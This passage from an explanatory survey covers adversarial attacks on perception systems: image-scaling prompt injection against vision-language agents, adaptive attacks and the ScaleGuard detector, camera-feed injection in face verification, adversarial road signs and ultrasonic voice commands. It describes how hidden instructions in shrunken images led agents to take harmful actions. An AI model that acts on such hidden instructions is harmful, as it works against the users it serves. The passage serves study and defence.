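| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues chose 64 by 64 pixels as a stress test and do not suggest that deployed models work at that size. VGG19, an image classifier from 2014, already took images of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack is therefore mainly a danger to systems that give a model very small copies of images, such as thumbnails.

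The team also placed the images on web pages visited by two agents, which could click on harmless controls or the attacker's. The agent built on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, against a baseline of 37.33%, but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, against 2.33%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. Each agent was tested on 300 cases, so the increases amount to five extra harmful actions for the Gemini agent and six for GPT-4o. Reading an instruction evidently led to an action much less often than one might expect from the Trail of Bits demonstration, though these agents had different tools and permissions.

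### Chameleon

An attacker can also use the model's replies to refine an altered image. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes a program that sends an altered image to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the reply, adjusts the alterations and tries again, up to 50 times. The score rises when the attack succeeds and falls when the changes are more visible. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

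The abstract of the December 2025 paper gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt. The result tables give 87 successes in 100 trials for one search method and 91 in 100 for another, and contain no figures for the non-adaptive attacks. The query counts are also puzzling, because the program queries the model in every round, yet the paper reports an average of 23.4 rounds per successful attack for the simpler search method and only 12.47 queries per trial. The tests covered 20 images and one model.

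None of these success rates deserves much weight. But the approach is plausible, because Xiao and colleagues had already used replies from commercial services to work out how those services shrank images.

### Different pictures, identical input

Averaging also loses information, even in images with no hidden message. The block with one black pixel averages 187.5, and so does a block with eight pixels at 200 and eight at 175, so it is impossible to tell from the average alone which block produced it.

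In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found different images that become identical when the preprocessing of real vision-language models shrinks them. Many scaling programs use whole-number weights, so the calculation before the final rounding is an exact multiplication by a matrix of integers, K. If a pattern of changes D satisfies KD = 0, then K(x + D) = Kx, so the images x and x + D produce exactly the same small copy. D also has to fit within the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image and be visible to a person.

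In one pair of images, based on a picture from a mathematics test, one version has three marks and the other has two. A person can see the difference, but the model receives identical data after the system shrinks them. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer cannot help unless the system goes back to the original image.

The September 2026 study examined 20 preprocessing configurations that use bicubic scaling. It found that the method could produce pairs of different images that become identical when shrunk for the 17 configurations that reduce images by a whole-number factor, but not for the other three. In tests on three models, all 45 constructed pairs reached the model as identical data, and none of the 147 control pairs did. Every other scaling method the team checked, including averaging, allowed such collisions at one or more factors.

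An attacker could in principle use a collision to hide a visible detail from a moderation filter, but not to insert an instruction, because the small copy stays the same. Creating a collision also takes some preparation. Cakiroglu and colleagues resized 200 ordinary test images so that a system would shrink them by a factor of exactly two. They obtained 48 colliding pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight.

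### Defences beyond smoothing

Trail of Bits recommends that systems stop shrinking images and instead limit the width and height of the pictures they accept. The model then receives the same picture the user sees, which prevents hidden text from appearing and also rules out the collisions. People with large photographs have to shrink them before uploading. If an app on their device does this without showing them the result, the model can still receive hidden text that they never saw.

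If a system must shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the copy that the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. A preview could have revealed the instructions in the Gemini CLI case, but it does not help when a service processes thousands of images without anyone looking at them.

According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defence is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This works however the instruction got in, and it would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft. The agent must not be able to change the confirmation settings, though, because earlier attackers of AI coding tools bypassed confirmation by changing the configuration. Confirmation also doesn't protect a photo classifier, where the wrong label itself may be the harm.

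A system can also try to detect altered images. One early method shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) found that two detectors of this kind missed small hidden patches, because the patches barely affected a comparison of the whole image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) introduced better detectors, which reliably caught attacks that replace the entire shrunken picture, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

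ScaleGuard, designed by Zhao and colleagues, applies a similar comparison to text. A model reads the full-size image and nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is missing at full size appears consistently in the copies. It would not detect a collision, in which a detail disappears.

ScaleGuard cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 61.4% to 24.3%. The team then gave the attacker access to the detector and retrained the image generator on eight images the detector had missed. The new attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. Under a stricter test of whether a model had read the hidden text, ScaleGuard reduced success from 15.7% to 5.7% for ordinary attacks and from 17.5% to 7.5% for the retrained ones. The last comparison includes only seven successful attacks, too few to rule out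 chance.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test and none of the 40 in the test with the retrained generator. But these samples are small. A detector that wrongly rejects 4% of harmless images would still accept 70 in a row about one time in 17. ScaleGuard also needs a model to read each image ten times, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay. The test against an adaptive attacker was mild, because it allowed only one round of retraining.

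## Replaced camera feeds in face verification

An uploaded photograph can come from anywhere, so a bank or government office verifying an applicant's identity often asks for live video from the applicant's phone. Software compares the face with the photo in an identity record, and a liveness check looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. But the applicant controls the phone, and a dishonest applicant can make it send a prepared video while the camera stays off.

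### The Shanghai invoice fraud

The best-documented criminal case comes from Shanghai. Lan (2021) reported on it in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏* for the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district had charged a group with issuing false value-added tax invoices, which a business can use to reduce its tax bill. To issue the invoices, the group registered shell companies on a government platform that checked the registrant's face.

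One suspect, who specialised in defeating face checks, described the method. The group bought a high-resolution portrait and the matching identity details for 30 yuan, less than US$5. An app turned the portrait into a video of the person nodding, shaking their head, blinking and opening their mouth. During the platform's face check, a modified phone kept its camera off and supplied the video instead. The group also defeated the face check in a widely used app for managing electronic business licences, which let it use the licences in the name of a company clerk.

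According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. Later that year, the Hongkou prosecutors presented what is evidently the same case at a press conference. Yuan (2021) reported in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* that the people who broke the face check were criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information. Yuan does not report any sentences or what happened to those who issued the invoices.

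Accounts of the loss differ. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists the case as a camera hijack attack in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures that carries the ATLAS text, states that the pair fraudulently collected $77 million. But Lan's figure of more than 500 million yuan, about US$76 million, is the total of price and tax printed on the false invoices, which nobody had to pay. The state could lose only the tax that buyers of the invoices avoided, and the South China Morning Post puts the group's own gains at no more than "millions of yuan". AVID also attributes the face check to Shanghai's tax office, whereas in Lan's account it belonged to the platform where the group registered its companies.

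### Criminals chose a cheaper method

AVID classifies the case as an adversarial example, and Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* lists "Evade AI Model" among its ATLAS steps. But the group did not need to calculate a perturbation like the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The software compared the faces correctly, since the video did show the person in the identity record, but that person was not present.

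Lan's article also describes a mathematical attack on the same kind of system. Researchers at RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used an algorithm and a single photograph to design a pair of glasses. Wearing the glasses, they unlocked 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes and defeated the face checks of more than ten financial and government apps. The experiment proved that such an attack was possible, but a laboratory experiment can't show whether criminals would make the effort to use it.

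The Shanghai group had less reason to, because it charged between 25 and 300 yuan for each face check it defeated, and a bought portrait and an animation app were enough. Lan found online chat groups of 100 to 300 people trading such services, and one seller offered a ready-modified phone for 1,650 yuan. A product manager at RealAI told Lan that most attacks at the time targeted the liveness check, though adversarial examples were a growing threat. This single case, told partly by a suspect, can't establish what most criminals do, but it is consistent with the phishing pages described earlier, whose creators also didn't use the mathematics.

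### Why a liveness check can accept a replaced feed

Standards bodies distinguish between two kinds of attack that use a false face. In a presentation attack, the attacker wears a mask or holds a photo or screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data before the software extracts the facial features. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the text of a European technical specification, places these at two of nine points where attackers can target a biometric system. Injection attacks of this kind are different from prompt injection and signal injection.

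A liveness check that analyzes only the image looks for signs that the camera has filmed a copy of a face. For example, a screen can leave a fine grid pattern in the image, and a printed face stays flat when it turns. An injected video lacks these signs because it replaces the camera feed and is never filmed from a screen or print.

If a face check receives only a video and classifies it as "live" or "not live", it returns the same result for a genuine recording of the victim whether the video comes from the camera or from a stored file. A more accurate check doesn't help, because the two inputs are identical. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, likewise notes that real footage of identity-theft victims can pass image analysis legitimately.

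An animated portrait is easier to catch because the animation may leave traces that a good detector can find. The liveness check therefore still gives some protection against injection, but how much depends on the quality of the forgery.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular design in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. This makes the problem worse, because even a secure server can check only the pictures the phone sends.

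The Shanghai group prepared its videos in advance, but attackers can now also forge a face live. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues describe both methods in *Virtual camera detection* (2025). Both use a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a physical camera. In the simpler method, the virtual camera supplies a prepared video. In the other, a real camera films the attacker, and software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's before passing on the picture.

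### How common the attacks are

Official bodies describe a growing problem but give no rate for it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, examined deepfakes in *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* in December 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Law summarises the findings in *FATF Publications*, writing that deepfakes were once rare but "have become increasingly prevalent", and that criminals can use them to get around banks' checks on customers. Deepfakes and injection attacks overlap but are different, because a criminal can show a camera a deepfake on a screen or inject a real video.

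Police cases show that some groups work on a large scale. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a network in Qingdao that made more than 50,000 moving face videos, which fraudsters used to pass face checks and register false accounts. A second entry, *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. AI wrote both summaries from news coverage, and neither specifies whether the fraudsters replaced a camera feed or showed the camera a screen.

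The tools have improved too. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analyses 17 face-swapping tools and related ways of injecting video. Many of the tools were still imperfect, but some could already produce a convincing impersonation in real time. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, December 2025) reports on a second camera-injection case in ATLAS. Working in a test environment, staff at iProov, which sells face verification, used face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass liveness checks under a false identity. The case is evidence that the method works, but not that criminals often use it.

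Only vendors offer figures on the growth of injection attacks. iProov (2026) counted 740% more of them on Apple's iOS in 2025. The company profits from concern about these attacks, and the percentage can't show how common they are without the starting number.

Independent testers have measured presentation attacks much more thoroughly than replaced feeds. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test series with three phases, which covered matching selfies to documents, authenticating documents and detecting presentation attacks. In the last phase, testers evaluated six liveness products that ask the user to do something and twelve that don't. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that one product accepted none of the false faces.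 That result covers photos, screens and masks, so a bank can't assume that the same product would stop a replaced feed.

### Defences beyond the picture

A replaced video may look flawless, so the strongest defences look for evidence of where it came from. One approach has the phone prove that its own camera recorded the video. The server sends a fresh random number, and a protected chip in the phone uses a secret key that apps can't read to sign the video together with that number. A replaced video has no valid signature, and a signed recording from an earlier session contains the wrong number.

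But the chip has to receive the images directly from the sensor. If it signs whatever the phone's operating system passes along, a modified phone can obtain a valid signature for a forged video. A security expert quoted by Lan recommended that manufacturers build a security module into their phones to stop attackers from bypassing the camera. In *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, Zhang (2024) presented work on such a "secure camera" for IIFAA, a Chinese industry alliance that includes phone makers and payment companies.

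Even a perfect signature proves only that the camera recorded the video. An attacker can still point the camera at a screen, so the service also needs a liveness check. The signature forces the attacker to use the camera, and the liveness check can then look for traces of a copy.

Another defence is to ask for something the attacker could not have prepared. If the system asks for three movements, each chosen at random from a list of four with repeats allowed, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences. A prerecorded video would match only one of them. But a live face swap can respond to all 64, because the attacker performs the movements and the software changes only the face. SecurityBrief US, reporting on the iProov case, says current tools reproduce the facial motion these checks require. Fixed lists of movements are now a weak defence, although more unusual requests may still expose a forgery.

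A service can also look for the virtual camera itself. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained a model on technical data about how cameras behave during a session, and they report that it can identify injected video. Because the model doesn't use the picture, it doesn't matter if the forgery is flawless. But the attacker controls the device that supplies the technical data and could try to imitate a real camera. As with the defences of image classifiers, only tests against adaptive attacks can show how long the method would keep working.

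### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for services that verify people's identities online for US federal agencies. The volume on identity checks, SP 800-63A-4, has a section on injected and forged media. It separates what a service must do from what it should do:

| Measure against injected or forged media | Status |
|---|---|
| Look for signs that no genuine sensor is in use, such as a virtual camera or a modified phone | Required |
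| Analyse all images and video for signs of forgery | Required |
| Send data only over authenticated, protected channels | Required |
| Make random requests, such as moving an object in front of the face | Required when a staff member attends by video |
| Authenticate the camera, or have the device prove that it is trustworthy | Recommended |
| Have people review the results of automated analysis | Recommended |

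The first requirement would have applied to the modified phone in Shanghai. The protected channel would not have helped, because the group replaced the video on the phone, before any encryption. Proof from the camera is only recommended, probably because many people apply with older phones or laptops that can't provide it. Random requests are required only when a staff member is present, so that rule would not have covered the Shanghai group, which faced an automated check.

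NIST also requires liveness checks to accept fewer than 7% of impostors in presentation attacks, but it sets no such limit for injection attacks. Instead, services must test their forgery detectors on available fakes, record how many the detectors miss and disclose the result on request to organisations that rely on the services. iProov tells customers that they must now "prove resistance" to injected deepfakes, but a service could miss a large share of the fakes and still meet the testing rule by documenting its miss rate. NIST warns that liveness checks are "not sufficient to address all possible cases", and its *Threats and Security Considerations* advises combining several measures.

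### What the European specification tests

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024, when no national or international standard covered the injection of biometric data. Under the specification, a laboratory tries to inject false data into a product and checks that legitimate users can still pass verification. The laboratory assesses the injection method and the injected content separately, because a product may be good at detecting virtual cameras and poor at detecting deepfakes, or the reverse.

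The laboratory rates each successful attack by the effort it required, including time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. This rating is more informative than a success rate alone. The Shanghai method would probably be rated easy, at least for anyone who could buy a modified phone.

CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years and planned to ask its members in late 2026, after two years, whether to make it a full European Standard. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition, has the same scope. Both exclude presentation attacks, which the older ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover, and evaluations of how well a manufacturer has implemented cryptographic protection such as secure chips. A buyer who relies on signed video from a trusted camera therefore needs a separate evaluation of the chip that signs it.

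## Printed patterns on road signs and vehicles

A stranger at the roadside can change what a passing car's camera sees but cannot replace the camera's feed. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a road-sign classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs.

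A perturbation as faint as the one in the panda image would not work on a street. The camera might not register it, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The attacker also can't control the background behind the sign. Most importantly, the pattern has to keep working as the car approaches and its view of the sign changes.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with changing viewpoints by including them in the optimization. The attacker first chooses a range of conditions, T. Each transformation t in T turns the attacker's image into something a camera might record, for example by rotating, shrinking or darkening it, or by adding noise. The attacker then looks for a single change δ that works well on average:

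minimise over δ: E over t in T of [ L(θ, t(x + δ), y*) + λ·d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ]

L is the loss for y*, the label the attacker wants. The term d measures how different the altered and original images look under the same transformation, λ is the weight on that difference, and E is the average over the conditions. This method is called expectation over transformation.

Because a program can't calculate the average over every possible condition, it draws a random batch of conditions at each step, computes the gradient for each one, and changes the image in the average direction. If darkening a patch helps the attack from the left but hurts it from the right, the two gradients largely cancel. Changes that help from most viewpoints build up over many steps. A pattern that works across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the image, which makes it easier for people to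 notice.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it correctly twice. They also coloured a baseball to pass as an espresso, and the classifier gave it that label in 59 of 100 photographs.

Eykholt and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time. They supplemented simulated transformations, which can miss physical effects, with photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the changes to chosen regions of the sign and added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

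### Stationary and drive-by tests

The team tested two classifiers it had built, one for American signs (LISA-CNN) and one mainly for German signs (GTSRB-CNN). For the stationary tests, it photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, a phone mounted in a car travelling at up to 20 mph filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier gave the speed limit the team had chosen.

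| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in stationary tests | Success in drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | No test |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

All five failures of the graffiti-style stickers came from within 10 feet of the sign.

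These are high rates, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The team knew both classifiers completely and left black-box attacks as an open question. It also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When it cropped the pictures at random instead, with most of the sign still in view, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other. (The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases.)

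A car's software first has to find the sign in an uncropped street scene, using an object detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both found the signs about as well as they found unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the patterns fooled classifiers but not detectors. Cropping closely and then resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which made the classifiers easier to attack. A detector places its box around the sign imprecisely, which shifts the pattern within the box, and the box also takes in some of the surroundings. The two classifiers worked on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to overcome. Lu and colleagues claimed only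 that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Eykholt's team soon extended its method to fool the detector YOLO, and others followed.

### Tests on commercial cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) targeted the sign-reading system of a production car without knowing its internals. They used their own classifier to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, then showed them on a television screen to a camera connected to a second classifier. They printed a small selection of the signs that fooled the second classifier and drove the car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

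Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so in almost every lap. Usually the car reported the wrong speed limit, but sometimes the system froze for about a minute, which the team also counted as a success. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the earlier selection, so it can't be used to predict how an average altered sign would perform. The result does show that an attacker can do much of the selection without the car.

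Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Ningfei Wang had also led the 2023 simulation of printed stop signs described earlier. To protect the manufacturers, the team named five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which one it had not tested.

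The team chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were RP₂, the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks, and its versions performed about as well as the originals or better. The team prepared each attack on two surrogate models, which gave six patterns for each type of sign.

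Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display 25 mph speed limits, with one car able to do both. That made five functions and 5 × 6 = 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each pattern three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

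| Car and function | Patterns that hid the sign | Car's memory of a sign no longer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | Gone within 20 seconds |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | At least 60 seconds |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | At least 60 seconds |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | At least 60 seconds |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | At least 60 seconds |

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also fooled one unidentified commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

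The other two combinations both targeted Car 2's stop-sign function and succeeded in all three runs. One of them used RP₂, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The average of 6.67% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any particular car. An attacker who finds a pattern that works on one car could probably use it against others of the same model with the same software.

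Three runs per combination can't rule out weaker effects. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail in all three runs in about 6% of cases. Wang and colleagues explain that testing one car took more than two hours, and that the light would have changed over a much longer session. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure includes all the cars sold by the five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

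### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how a car handles a sign after detecting it. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed it, which the team calls spatial memorization.

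Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to succeed every time, because one detection is enough for the car to store it. If the attack has a 90% chance of working each time, the chance that it works throughout is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

To make the car detect a sign that isn't there, the attacker needs to succeed only once. Even if the chance each time is just 10%, the overall chance is

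1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

The measures in the paper follow the same logic but don't assume a fixed number of chances or a constant success rate. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one, fᵢ for hiding a sign and gᵢ for faking one. They then calculate

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − gᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for faking attacks

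The symbol ∏ means multiplying the results for all n stretches. The number of chances is d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the car must detect a sign to store it in memory. Since the team didn't know t exactly, it averaged the results over values from 0.05 seconds, the length of a single camera frame, to one second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, which gives it about three chances if t is one second and 54 if t is 0.05 seconds.

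The team applied the hiding measure to stop signs with the three attacks, using models whose internals the attacker knew:

| Attack | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden | Calculated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. This failure at close range was enough to defeat the attack, though the average barely reflects it. When the team tried the attacks on six other research models, the average fell from 39.1% of frames to a calculated success rate of 12.6%, much closer to its result on the cars.

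These calculations probably make hiding look harder than it is because, like the example with 20 chances, they treat each moment as independent. But the pattern, the model and usually the light stay the same throughout the approach, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. If all 20 chances in the example succeeded or failed together, the 90% chance of hiding a sign would remain 90%, and the 10% chance of faking one would remain 10%. The real figures should lie between these and the figures for independent chances.

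Under this measure, an attack also fails if the car detects the sign at the last moment. At 25 mph, a driver first warned 10 metres before a stop sign has less than a second to react. The speed of the road test favoured the cars, because by the team's formula, a car at 5 mph has five times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 25 mph.

Memory can't fully explain the low success rate. Car 1 stored a sign for at most 20 seconds, yet none of the six patterns fooled it, and the only car that an attack fooled had a long memory. The cars' detectors must have differed in other ways, but their software is secret. Wang and colleagues describe spatial memorization as only a possible major factor.

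### Faking a sign and changing one

The formulas also imply that researchers' comparisons of attacks have often been misleading. One version of SIB hides signs and another fakes them. The hiding version seemed stronger when measured by the share of frames in which the attack worked, but the faking version was stronger once Wang and colleagues took memory into account. On models the attacker knew, hiding succeeded 45.1% of the time and faking 87.6%. On the six other models, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and faking 64.2%.

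A defence against hiding attacks only has to restore detection once, whereas a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment. The team did not test any defences. A manufacturer could require the car to detect a sign for longer before storing it, but according to the formulas, this would make signs harder to fake and easier to hide.

Altered signs that a car misreads, like those of Morgulis and colleagues, are a different case. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but a speed-limit attack has to work close up if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test which reading the cars keep.

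The results of a later attack fit the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced DiffSign, which makes a car report a sign that isn't there. The researchers tested it on the systems of two leading car brands. They drove past each fake ten times on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs. The test used different cars and had a different goal, so its results don't contradict the failure of the hiding attacks.

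Anyone can print an ordinary speed-limit sign and put it by the road, and a working system ought to read it. This is much simpler than making a fake sign with an adversarial pattern, which is useful to an attacker only if people are less likely to recognise it as a sign or if the car detects it more reliably than a plain copy.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) presents an attack that places patches along the edge of a sign. Its physical tests used four recognition models rather than commercial cars, and prints on A4 paper, which are much smaller than real road signs. Earlier attacks transferred poorly to commercial cars, so it is unclear from these results whether the patches would work on them.

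### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

Printed patterns can also cover the vehicle itself, to hide it from roadside cameras. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of the cybersecurity company SIXCYBER, tested one at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in patterned vinyl and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety. Flock's cameras read number plates and can also identify a vehicle by features such as its make, colour and damage.

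The pattern came from Swearingen's project noRecognition, which aims to let people avoid automated tracking. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), a program generates a pattern and checks whether detection software still finds the object underneath. If it does, the program changes the pattern and tries again. Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests and could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. Fast Company Middle East reports that most of the project's patterns are repeating tiles, so that a camera picks up the design whichever part of a garment is in view.

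The open-source detectors served as surrogates for the Flock camera's detector, and the drive past the camera tested whether the pattern also worked on it. Swearingen called the test a success, but Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) pointed out that it was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

The video showed a more mixed result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen believes the camera takes and saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows.

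The test therefore used a real Flock camera and its confidence values, not just open-source software. But Carscoops does not report whether the camera belonged to a working surveillance network, which software version it ran or how many times the car drove past. Without the number of passes, there is no attack success rate to compare with the 6.67% for road signs.

It is also unclear how much the pattern itself contributed, because covering a car's windows hides one of its most recognisable features, whatever is printed on the vinyl. A fair comparison would need a second car with the same surfaces covered in a plain or random design, and Carscoops mentions no such test.

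As with hiding a stop sign, the pattern may have to work for as long as the car is in view, if one frame above the threshold is enough to trigger a photograph. A network of cameras would give the system many more chances to detect the car. The wrap is also impractical because it covers windows, blocking the driver's view, and makes the car very easy for people to recognise. Carscoops mentions a less conspicuous alternative by the journalist Benn Jordan, a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but disrupts the software that reads it.

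Fast Company Middle East reports that noRecognition keeps its most effective patterns off its website, so that camera operators can't use them to train their models. The patterns would be hard to keep secret once people drove cars wrapped in them. Cameras would still record the cars, so an operator who kept the video could find them by eye and train the detector on those frames.

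## Voice commands sent by ultrasound and laser

People nearby can usually see a printed pattern that misleads a camera, but they may not notice an attack on a microphone, because microphones respond to some signals that people can't hear. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent voice commands to phones, computers, a smart speaker and a car by ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. This is signal injection, because the speech models transcribed the commands correctly but the microphones' output contained speech that nobody had spoken aloud.

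### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

The output of a perfectly linear microphone contains only the frequencies that reach it. Real microphones and their amplifiers also add a small distortion that grows with the square of the input. Zhang and colleagues write the output as

output = A·s(t) + B·s(t)²

where s(t) is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. With ordinary speech, the squared term makes little difference. The attacker designs a sound for which it matters a great deal, using the same method as AM radio. A steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier, grows stronger and weaker in step with the speech signal m(t):

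s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft)

Since cos²(x) = ½ + ½cos(2x), squaring this sound gives

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))²·cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, far above hearing. The first part no longer contains the carrier. Multiplied by B and written out, it is

B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)²

The constant B/2 makes no sound, and the middle term is the original speech. The last term is a distortion that some defences check for.

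Suppose the "speech" is a single 400 Hz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz. The modulated sound then consists of three inaudible tones, at 24.6, 25 and 25.4 kHz. Squaring multiplies these tones by one another, and the product of two tones contains tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. The 25 kHz tone differs from each of the other two by 400 Hz, and these two contributions add up to the original tone. The outer two differ by 800 Hz and produce a tone a quarter as strong, which comes from the m(t)² term.

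Devices have a filter that removes ultrasound before the signal becomes digital. But the filter comes after the microphone and amplifier, so the 400 Hz tone already exists and passes through like any other audible sound.

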